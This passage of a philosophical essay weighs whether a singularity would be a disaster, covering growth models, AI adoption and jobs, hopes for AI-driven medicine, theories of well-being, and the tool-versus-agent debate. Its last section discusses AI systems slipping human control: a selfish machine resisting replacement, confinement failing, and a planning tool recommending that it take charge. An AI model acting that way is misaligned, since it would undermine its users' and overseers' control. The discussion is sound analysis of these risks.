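| Next era, if 250 times as fast | about 3 weeks | about 100,000-fold |

Premise (2) would be very hard to deny in such an economy. Even at the slower of the two new rates, the economy would grow 256-fold while a builder waited two years for planning permission, and it would double sixteen times during a four-year degree. There would also be little warning. Hanson calculates that if the new transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth.

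Hanson himself expects a doubling time of a week to a month, which is shorter than in the table. The difference probably comes from his model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In his preferred version, the true doubling time of the industrial era is 6.3 years, and the world economy is still slowly approaching it. Dividing 6.3 years by a speed-up as large as the earlier ones gives about two weeks.

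He also fitted a second model to the same data, with an extra growth mode between farming and industry. It fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but its possible values for the next doubling time range from less than three weeks to four years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by about 19% a year. That would be extraordinary, but people in some countries have lived through short periods of growth fairly close to that rate.

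The timing is even less certain. One method in the preferred model puts the next jump in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had already passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. Other methods give dates between 2067 and 2120. He also checked what each model would have predicted from data up to 1900. The second model predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and output grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the full arrival of industry forty years too late.

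More seriously, there are only two jumps to extrapolate from, or three if the growth of animal brains counts as an earlier era. The data are also thin. Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, the oldest of which rely on genetic evidence about how many people were alive up to two million years ago. One participant in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an online discussion of long-run growth, had modelled the same history and said the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might be no better than verbal debate.

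His own model has no separate eras. The growth rate of output, y, is proportional to y^B. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger, and output becomes infinite at a definite date. He estimated B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC. But when he fitted the model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output being as high as it actually was in 1820. He took this as a sign that growth may come in jumps. Another participant thought that if growth hadn't accelerated smoothly, it was most likely too irregular in each era before industry for a simple curve to describe.

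We can't predict the date or speed of the next jump from the record of past growth. But the record does show that a long period of steady growth is weak evidence that growth will stay steady. A farmer in 1600 could have pointed to several thousand years of steady growth, before growth sped up. In the abstract of one version of his paper, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open how much weight such trends deserve.

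Even a huge jump in output might not affect everyone. Hanson imagines billions of tiny robots packed into skyscrapers, where high rents would keep most people out. If nearly all the growth happened there, villages elsewhere might change much less than total output did. They would be safe from disruption only as long as the robots' economy didn't compete for their land, energy or customers.

### The case for slow disruption

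The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known reasons to doubt premise (2) in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades."

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is important and that its abilities will keep improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and explain that its impact comes at the end of a long process. Developers train a model, companies turn it into products, people learn when to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limit. The last one often requires many parties to act together, which is why air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone knows the drawbacks.

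Better models don't remove these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI usually speeds up a part of the work that wasn't the bottleneck, because earlier technologies had already made it quick. In some fields the gains also cancel out. If the lawyers on both sides of a case can draft documents ten times as fast, the court may receive ten times as many documents.

This is a strong argument about existing organisations, but it assumes that people will keep doing the work of adoption. AI systems can increasingly write the software that connects them to a company's records, and can teach the staff to use it. A society can also adopt a technology without its old institutions adapting, because new firms that rely on machines from the start can take customers from old ones. Hanson expects fast machine minds in positions of authority to displace slow human committees. Courts and regulators are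 better protected than firms because nobody can set up rivals to them. Air traffic control is a good example of the problem partly because it has no competitors either.

Slow change isn't necessarily mild either. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor write about slow adoption but objects that slow adoption doesn't make AI comparable to earlier technologies. The turn to farming supports her, since it was the slowest of the three cases in the first table and probably changed life the most. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they care mainly about whether there is time to respond. Narayanan linked the dispute to policy in this way in an interview with Persuasion, since ordinary policy tools suit a change that takes decades much better than one that takes a year or two.

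A contributor to the IMF's magazine (2025) argues that history should make people wary of extreme predictions about AI, because railways and computers raised equally far-reaching hopes and fears. But this is mostly a reason to doubt predictions of sudden ruin or paradise. Railways did change where people lived and what they ate, so a forecast of broad disruption would have been right.

Eden reports that Chaisson denies superintelligence would be a special step. That claim is about its importance on a cosmic scale, so employment figures could not confirm or refute it. But the claim isn't especially reassuring, because if superintelligence is just one more step in a series that includes cultural and technological change, the turn to farming is a fair guide to how much it might change people's lives.

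### Adoption and jobs in 2026

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, reached nearly 53% "population-level adoption" within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Stanford HAI also found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI and 70% used generative AI in at least one business function, though the use of AI agents was still at an early stage. The report's co-chairs say the field is growing faster than the systems around it can adapt, which is almost exactly premise (2).

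Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effect depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The next release, GPT-5, chose the model automatically and raised the figure sharply. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

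The doctors' figures are old for this field, but the distinction still matters when reading newer ones. A bank with 50,000 employees counts as a user of generative AI if its marketing department drafts leaflets with it. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, or roughly $500 per person, up 54% from a year earlier. That is a large benefit from a mostly free product, but it is far from the end of human affairs as people knew them.

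Call centres are a better test, because chatbots can do much of the work. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

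The Philippines, where call centres are a major industry, seems to be gaining jobs instead. In November 2026 the Straits Times reported, in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, that the industry association counted about 60,000 additional workers in 2025. The two figures are compatible because the Philippine one includes other outsourced office work, and because one country can gain jobs while the world loses them, especially if companies in rich countries are still moving work abroad. An industry association has an interest in good news, but that is no reason to dismiss its count.

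A fall of 5.3% in under three years is less than 2% a year. This is a modest decline, and employers could manage much of it by not replacing people who leave. Still, it followed more than a decade of growth, and the lower pay resembles, on a small scale, what happened in Britain before 1840. The timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused the fall.

The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor on daily life. When people asked them in 2025 what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look pretty much the same, and for most people it still does. They were less accurate about AI research. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but within a year AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision.

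This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrived. By July 2026 this exception was part of the main argument. In a keynote talk in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That is probably true, but (2) doesn't require such a sudden change. If most office work disappeared over eight years, schools and pension systems still couldn't keep up.

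Hanson explains why stable employment figures are weak evidence about the future by picturing human tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. On a steep shore, each rise floods only a few tasks, and people who do related work may earn more. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists. If the shore leads up to a wide, flat plateau, the figures look much the same until the water reaches the edge, and then a small further rise floods an enormous number of jobs.

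Nobody knows whether such a plateau exists. Hanson expected one because he thought the first human-level machines would be copies of human brains, whose abilities would match people's at most tasks. Today's systems are much more uneven. They can prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, but they still fail at some ordinary debugging. Such systems would replace people at some tasks before others, which would give people more time to move to other work and make a single sudden loss of most jobs less likely.

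Premise (2) is therefore too strong as a general rule, since progress in mathematics has already sped up enormously without outpacing the institutions that most people depend on. The premise becomes very plausible if machine progress spreads to the whole economy and output doubles within months or a few years. The words "at large" are justified only under the same condition. By 2026 a great many people were using AI, but for most of them the change was still shallow and fairly easy to undo.

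### Predicting what comes after

Wage data and growth curves may still be useful here, though some people would object that nobody can predict anything beyond the singularity. The comparison with a black hole encourages this objection, but astronomers can measure a black hole's mass from outside and predict fairly well what it will do to a nearby star. Similarly, a spectator who couldn't guess a single move by the chess computer Deep Blue could still have bet that it would beat him, because he only had to know that it was strong and designed to win.

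The aims of a superintelligence would be harder to know than those of a chess computer, and its effects would depend on people's reactions, which forecasters struggle to predict even now. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described what AI would be like in the years up to 2026. His predictions about the technology were strikingly accurate, but he mostly got even the direction of its social effects wrong, as he later acknowledged. Much of the uncertainty about a singularity is therefore ordinary uncertainty about society, which exists well before any singularity.

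If the bold claim is nevertheless true, and what follows is completely unpredictable, then nobody can infer disruption, ruin or bliss. The machines might leave for the asteroid belt, for example, and people might carry on much as before. Anyone who accepts the bold claim therefore has to give up (3) as well as (4).

A pessimist might answer that if we can't predict what a powerful machine would do, we should expect disaster. People need breathable air, a narrow range of temperatures and a steady supply of food, and most ways a powerful machine could rearrange the planet would remove at least one of these. This may be a good argument, but it relies on knowledge of what human bodies need and on an assumption about which rearrangements are likely. It is therefore a prediction, and anyone who makes it can no longer claim that prediction is impossible. The same is true of an optimist who expects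 greater intelligence to bring greater kindness.

The philosopher David Roden gives a more careful account of what people can't know in *The Disconnection Thesis*, his 2012 chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*. He starts from the system that people form with their tools, institutions and domesticated animals. A machine belongs to this system as long as it depends on the system and plays some part in it. It becomes posthuman when it disconnects, becoming independent enough to pursue its own ends outside the system.

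The definition leaves open whether posthumans would be brilliant or fairly dim, and friendly or hostile. Roden thinks their nature might emerge only as the process that produces them runs, in which case nobody could predict it. But he allows that people might come to understand posthumans quite well by studying them once they existed.

If Roden is right, unpredictability rules out only some judgments about good and evil. People can't say in advance whether posthuman lives would be worth living, or whether posthumans would care about anything people value, but they can predict some of the effects on humans. If the software that ran a country's power grid disconnected, the country would have to replace it or do without electricity, whatever the software went on to do. Large-scale disconnection would therefore be a reason to expect disruption. Whether people ended up worse off would depend on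 how many of the systems they rely on disconnected, how quickly they could build substitutes, and whether the posthumans competed with them for land and energy.

Roden concludes that to judge posthuman lives properly, people would have to create some posthumans or become posthuman themselves, and they might not be able to undo either step. The first farmers had a milder version of this problem. If any of them noticed that their children were growing up shorter, they probably already had too many children to feed without farming.

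## How machine intelligence could improve human life

About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease or the effects of ageing. Whether a singularity would be a disaster depends on how it compares with a world in which those deaths continue, and the hopeful case starts from this comparison. Its defenders can accept that machine intelligence would overturn medicine, work and government. They deny premise (4), that disruption on this scale would be a disaster, because much of what it would end is suffering.

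Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives the most detailed version of the case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what could happen in the following five to ten years if everything went right. His answer includes reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, the end of most cancer, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. AI companies profit from such hopes, and he admits that their talk about benefits can sound like propaganda, but he states his assumptions clearly enough for others to check them.

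Altman makes larger promises with less explanation in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. Once machines build the data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall to nearly the cost of electricity. Altman says an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, so at 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand queries would cost about five cents. Physical goods would become cheap too, as robots that mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories build more robots.

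The two men disagree about how much upheaval this would involve. Altman thinks living through it will feel "impressive but manageable", because people can adapt to almost anything. This is an objection to premise (2), that progress at machine speed outruns people's ability to adapt. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi complains that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Altman's reassurance that people will still love their families and swim in lakes is weak, since people did both before and after the turn to farming. Amodei writes in a footnote that the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence, so he comes close to accepting (2). His optimism depends instead on how good the results would be. This is a safer position for an optimist, because evidence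 of upheaval doesn't refute it.

### From an idea to a cured patient

To cure a disease, someone has to discover a treatment, test it on people, manufacture it and get it to patients. Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help at each step. A laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow gains little from a cleverer biologist, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects clever systems to find ways around some of these in time, for instance by using cells in a dish to learn what now requires experiments on live animals.

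Amodei is most hopeful about scientific discovery. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are new tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks they depend mainly on talent, because the same few scientists often make several of them, on small budgets, and years after they first became possible. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that machines could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He strongly doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

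The delay over CRISPR looks like a waste only in hindsight, because a biologist in the 1980s had thousands of bacterial oddities to choose from and no way of telling which one would matter. Scientists who make several discoveries may also owe the later ones partly to the money and students the first one brought. So talent probably explains less than Amodei thinks. Still, a million extra biologists could look into far more oddities at once, and they wouldn't need to guess right so often.

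Some of his forecasts go further than the trends he bases them on. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, and he takes this to mean that human scientists would eliminate most cancer this century anyway, with a reduction of 95% or more possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. Life expectancy did almost double in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, but mostly because fewer children died, as he acknowledges. A second doubling, to 150, would require drugs that slow ageing itself. He mentions drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, but a 50% gain on a life expectancy of 75 would only raise it to about 112.

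Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, gives some idea of how much time AI saves in practice. The disease scars the lungs and affects about 5 million people. Half of them die within three to four years, and existing drugs slow the damage without stopping it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how researchers used AI to pick a protein called TNIK as the target and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. They had a candidate drug about 18 months after finding the target. *AI Meets IPF*, by members of the same team, puts the time from the start of the project to the first clinical tests at 30 months.

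The first trial of rentosertib in patients was small. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, 71 people took one of three doses or a placebo for up to 12 weeks. The main result concerns forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that it rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, with a 95% range of 11 to 186. In the placebo group it fell by 20 millilitres, with a range from a fall of 116 to a rise of 76. A rough calculation from these ranges puts the drug's advantage between slightly below zero and about 250 millilitres, so rentosertib may well work, but the trial could not rule out chance. The results on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

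A much larger trial began in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company behind the drug, plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and follow them for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of this trial if things go well, which is about as long as a typical patient survives. If AI had reduced the 18 months of early work to a single day, patients would get the drug a year and a half sooner, but the trials and approval would still take several years.

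Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistical theory supports this, since the number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months. If machines designed drugs with very large effects, testing would speed up too, at least for diseases in which a cure shows quickly.

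Ageing is a much harder case, because it takes decades to find out whether a drug adds decades to people's lives. Amodei concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within ten years and not yet know it. He hopes for biomarkers, measurements in the body that researchers could use instead of waiting. Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which are biomarkers of this kind. But a drug could change what a clock measures without changing how long anyone lives, and researchers can only rule this out by following patients for years.

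Slow trials would matter less if thousands ran at once, and Amodei relies on this. Jack Clark, who worked with him at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic with him, looked at what it would require. *Import AI 480* gives Clark's definition of the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. In October 2026 he told the IMF, in a lecture published as *Import AI 477* (2026), that AI could reverse the long decline in research productivity. He needed almost 40 years to gain the experience to give his speech, whereas people can copy an AI system at once. Clark imagined a billion virtual scientists working under the world's ten million human ones, a hundred each. There would then be far too few laboratories, and inventing many new drugs would be useless if doctors could test only a handful. A thousand trials the size of rentosertib's would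 need 320,000 patients. He urged governments to start building laboratories and robots now.

Clark also cited modelling by Anthropic in which US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030 if AI systems can do a broad range of tasks unaided and spread quickly. Output is now a little over $30 trillion, so this would require growth of roughly 8 or 9% a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is less than half the slowest rate Robin Hanson forecast for a new economic era.

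The last step is to get the benefits to people. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health gains could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and he thinks a one-time vaccine would help a good deal. He is less sure about incomes. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present level of output per person in five to ten years. Sub-Saharan Africa's output per person is about $2,000, and at that rate it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's is around $13,000, so catching up would take the full ten years, and longer if the population kept growing.

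A product can fail to help people even when it is cheap and needs neither a laboratory nor a regulator's approval. Imagine three schools that receive the same AI tutor. In the first, teachers build lessons around it, and the students get far more practice than one adult could give them. In the second, the students seldom open it, so it makes almost no difference. In the third, the students let it do exercises they needed to do themselves, and they learn less than before.

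All three schools use the same software, so a smarter model might do little for the second or third. A student with few textbooks and a crowded classroom also has more to gain from any extra help. Human constraints like these are one reason Amodei is less confident about AI's effect on poverty and inequality than about its ability to invent things.

### Making people more intelligent

Amodei mostly imagines machines that work for people much like those alive today. Supporters of intelligence amplification want to raise human intelligence itself. Eden notes that their scenarios include unlimited memory and ever faster recall. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to become more intelligent by merging with machines. In remarks collected in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he argues that reaching new frontiers is the whole point of being human, and that machine intelligence,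 which people made, expands who they are. The philosopher David Pearce puts more faith in biology. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he expects people to become superintelligent by rewriting their own genes, and he wants to use the same techniques to abolish suffering.

One attraction of this route is that the superintelligent beings would be people, or at least start out as people, with human attachments. It would also be slower. If each round of genetic improvement takes a human generation of about 25 years, a developer whose training runs last three months could complete a hundred of them in the same time. Implants and drugs for adults would be quicker, but they would need trials like rentosertib's. Slower change would give schools and governments more time to adapt, but machines would probably become superintelligent first unless people held them back.

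The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a radically enhanced person would still be the same person. In a passage that Fortune reprints, she warns that people who enhance themselves too much may end their lives without knowing it. Suppose a surgeon replaces 5% of a woman's brain with faster electronic parts every year for twenty years. The person at the end remembers her childhood and answers to her name. If being her requires having her living brain, she died at some point along the way, but if it only requires that each stage carries on the memories, character and plans of the one before, she survived. Asking her wouldn't settle the matter, because she would sincerely say that she survived in either case.

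Kurzweil's supporters can point out that a woman of sixty has little in common with the child she was at five, yet nobody thinks the child died. Schneider could answer that both have the same brain. Derek Parfit avoids this dispute in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by arguing that what matters is how much psychological connection remains, which is a matter of degree, and that there may be no further fact about whether the later person is really you. On his view, someone who gained a better memory would lose almost nothing, while someone whose tastes and loyalties were completely redesigned could lose most of what they hoped to preserve. This seems the most useful way to think about enhancement, since it replaces a question that no experiment could answer with one that people can partly judge for themselves. It also means that Schneider's objection is serious only for drastic changes, which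 are the ones that would make people superintelligent.

### What would make a life better

Philosophers have three main theories of well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain matter, so a life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains. Desire theorists think a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled. The desires must actually be fulfilled, so a man who wants a faithful wife is worse off if she is unfaithful, even if he never finds out. Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if well informed. Objective-list theorists think certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The lists vary but usually include health, knowledge, friendship and achievement.

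A cure for pulmonary fibrosis would improve patients' lives on all three theories, because they would suffer less, get something nearly all of them want, and regain their health. The same is true of cures for malaria and severe depression, and therefore of most of what Amodei hopes for in medicine. The theories differ on how machines might improve the lives of people who are already healthy.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the classic test. Scientists offer to connect you to a machine that gives you any experiences you like. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would be floating in a tank with electrodes in your brain, and you wouldn't know it. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things and to be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank does neither. A hedonist must say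 that you should accept if the experiences would be more pleasant than real life. A desire theory implies that you would be worse off if you wanted to write a novel, but not if you only wanted to feel like a novelist. An objective list theory implies that you would lose the achievement and the friend.

Hedonists reply that people may refuse simply because they prefer what they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and that they could now leave. When he told them that in reality they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, only about half wanted to leave. This makes it harder to treat Nozick's example as a refutation of hedonism, but it doesn't support hedonism much either, since the students who stayed may have wanted to keep the families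 and projects they thought they had.

Nick Bostrom described a more worrying case in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A superintelligence might bring about a world that people today would judge desirable but that is in fact a "false utopia", in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. Suppose a machine ordered to make everyone content removes people's curiosity and ambition. They spend pleasant days by the sea and never want anything they can't have. Unlike the people in Nozick's tank, they aren't deceived, and none of them complain.

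A hedonist can object to this change only if people could have had even more pleasure. A desire theorist has to choose which desires count, because the change fully satisfies the desires people have afterwards but takes away something many of them cared about before. An objective list theorist would clearly count it as a loss, since people know less and achieve less. All three should be troubled that the change is permanent. Someone who is unsure which theory is right has a reason to avoid any irreversible change that would be terrible according to one of them. Even a convinced hedonist might want some people to remain curious, in case they discover better pleasures.

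In the third case, nobody needs to work, and many optimists expect this to be normal. Altman says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have "fake jobs". He hopes the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people who do them. Amodei argues that a task isn't meaningless just because an AI system could do it better. Few people are the best in the world at anything, and he enjoys trying to cycle up a mountain faster even though others are much quicker. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships.

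His example works because the point of cycling for pleasure is the cycling itself, whereas a cancer researcher also wants a cure. If a machine found one tomorrow, she would have what she wanted for her patients, and it would be wrong of her to wish it hadn't. But she may also have wanted to help find it, and she no longer could. Researchers like her would gain as potential patients but lose as workers. A physics student in Tokyo asked Clark which experiments people should still do themselves and which they should leave to AI, and Clark told the IMF that he didn't know the answer.

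In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom argues that losing jobs is only part of the problem. In what he calls deep redundancy, people also lose the practical reasons to exercise, learn things and bring up their own children. A drug could make you as fit as a year of running would, and a machine might be a better parent. Bostrom thinks a good deal would be left: pleasure, rich experience, activities people do for their own sake, goals they set themselves, and the demands of custom and of other people. A machine might sing better at a wedding, but the couple may want their friend to do it. Games are the clearest example of goals people set themselves. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, as when a golfer uses a club instead of carrying the ball to the hole by hand. He thought people in a utopia would do little besides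 play games.

Some philosophers doubt that this would be enough. Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that a meaningful life requires active engagement with things worth caring about, not just enjoyment. On her view, a man who happily counts blades of grass all day has a purpose but not a meaningful life. John Danaher, in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), welcomes the end of jobs but worries that machines will also take over the search for truth and the relief of suffering, so that what people did would make little difference to the world. He proposes integrating people more closely with technology so that they keep contributing, which brings back amplification and Schneider's objection.

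People who lose their jobs tend to become much less satisfied with their lives, which seems to support the critics. But the cause may be the shame of being out of work when others expect you to have a job. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used German survey data and found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied when they reached retirement, although their daily lives hardly changed. This shame would disappear if nobody worked. That is encouraging for hedonists, but it doesn't answer Wolf, who could say that contented pensioners may still be missing something. These pensioners also weren't redundant in Bostrom's sense, since their grandchildren may well have needed them.

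| Case | Pleasure | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure for a painful, fatal disease | Better | Better for nearly everyone | Better |
| Experience machine | Better if it feels better | Worse for anyone who wants real friends or achievements | Worse |
| Contented world without curiosity | Better if it is pleasant | Better by the new desires, often worse by the old ones | Worse |
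| Life in which no work is needed | Probably better, if shame and boredom disappear | Worse for those who want other people to need them | More time for friendship, less achievement |

Objective-list theorists also disagree among themselves about a world where machines make the discoveries. If knowledge is on the list because understanding things is good for a person, a proof that no human can follow does not benefit mathematicians, though it may still help an engineer build a better scanner. Clark asked the IMF audience which parts of science people should insist on truly understanding. A hedonist would say only the parts that people enjoy or need for their safety.

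The hopeful case is therefore strongest for the most familiar benefits. Curing common diseases would be an enormous gain on every theory, and Bostrom would accept a substantial risk of catastrophe to get benefits of this kind. Longer lives are almost as certain to be a gain, provided the extra years are healthy. The theories conflict over changes to what people want and enjoy, but they all support curing diseases first, because people would then have more years in which to decide about the rest.

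## Whether a machine intelligence would stay a tool

Amodei's hopes for medicine assume that the machines work on what people ask them to. A million virtual biologists would help malaria patients only if they studied malaria. People tend to take it for granted that machines will do as asked, because nearly every machine so far has been a tool, which serves its user's purposes and has none of its own. An agent is a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal over time.

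A hammer is a tool. It can injure someone, but it has no goal and does nothing once the carpenter puts it down. A route planner works out the steps of a journey, but the driver picks the destination, steers the car and can ignore the advice. An AI that only answers questions is much the same, as long as somebody thinks about the answers. If a manager forwards every answer to the staff as an order, the AI is running the department, although the software hasn't changed. An AI that runs a business is an agent, because the owner only tells it to make a profit, and for months it decides what to buy, whom to hire and how to respond to rivals.

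The AI that runs the business could still be a tool, because the two definitions overlap. A system can choose all of its own steps and still serve only its user's purposes, as a good accountant does at work. It stops being a tool when it pursues something its user doesn't want. Agency doesn't cause this, but it makes mistakes about the goal more harmful. If a route planner looks for the shortest route when the driver wanted the fastest, she loses ten minutes. If the business AI aims for high profits this quarter when the owner wanted a healthy company, it may sell the warehouses before he notices the mistake.

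### The debate over tools and agents

Good's condition that the ultraintelligent machine be "docile enough" to explain how to control it is strange, because people would be relying on the machine's own advice. They could safely follow that advice only if they could check it or already had reason to trust the machine. In an earlier piece, Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be a single machine "oracle" controlled by the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it. He treated selfishness there as an obstacle to progress rather than a danger to people, and his solution was to let the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger.

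Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequences. In his view, such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He doubted that locking it up would work, because a mind that ran a million times as fast as its keepers would have nearly two years to think for every minute of theirs. He also argued that built-in rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the unrestricted one. The comparison with rabbits is weaker than it looks, because developers, unlike rabbits, build the other mind and have a say in what it aims at, even if they use that say badly.

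Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) made the best-known case for tools. It explained why his charity evaluator, GiveWell, would not recommend the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute hoped to work out friendly goals for a superintelligent agent in advance. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for the agent's friendliness. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would risk the world on an untested theory.

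He then asked why anyone needed an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver does what she likes with it. Karnofsky describes software of this kind as having two steps:

1. Calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data.
2. Show the user the result, with its likely consequences and the alternatives.

An agent has the same first step, but its second step is to carry out the action. Programmers can usually separate the two steps and leave out the second. The resulting tool might misread a question, but it would have no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to get the user to do anything. Karnofsky distinguishes it from a confined agent that answers questions but might have plans of its own.

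Even a route planner isn't entirely passive, because when thousands of drivers follow its directions, the traffic changes, sometimes for the worse. The essay *Tools want to become agents* raises another problem. Suppose someone asks a very capable planning tool for the best way to use all of his resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. He can refuse, but then he has to accept a plan that scores worse on the measure he chose.

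Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to win a race for power. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore the institute's safety theory too, and that security measures were the way to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good answer to the institute, but it means conceding that a person who chooses to use a tool isn't protected from anyone else's agent.

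The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will outcompete tools, partly for economic reasons. A firm can trade faster if its trading program doesn't have to wait for a human supervisor to approve its decisions. Supervisors may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs team up, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

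Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think should learn faster than one that takes whatever it is given. He offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always decline to act and so can do anything a tool can and sometimes more. But the proof assumes that the agent has learnt when not to act, which people who fear agents doubt. Language models also acquired much of their knowledge without acting on the world, by predicting text that people had written. Gwern's claim has looked better, though, since developers began to rely heavily on trial and error, in which a model attempts a task and training reinforces whatever succeeded.

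In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) tried to avoid the choice between one obedient mind and one dangerous one. He expected superhuman ability to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a limited task. A translation service could be better than any human translator and still have no aims beyond translating the text it was given. AI research is itself a collection of tasks, so services could speed it up without any single agent in control. Agents would be one product among many. Drexler also thought competition would give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to machines. He acknowledged that the services could help somebody build a dangerous agent, and that more research was needed on keeping a system of services from behaving like one.

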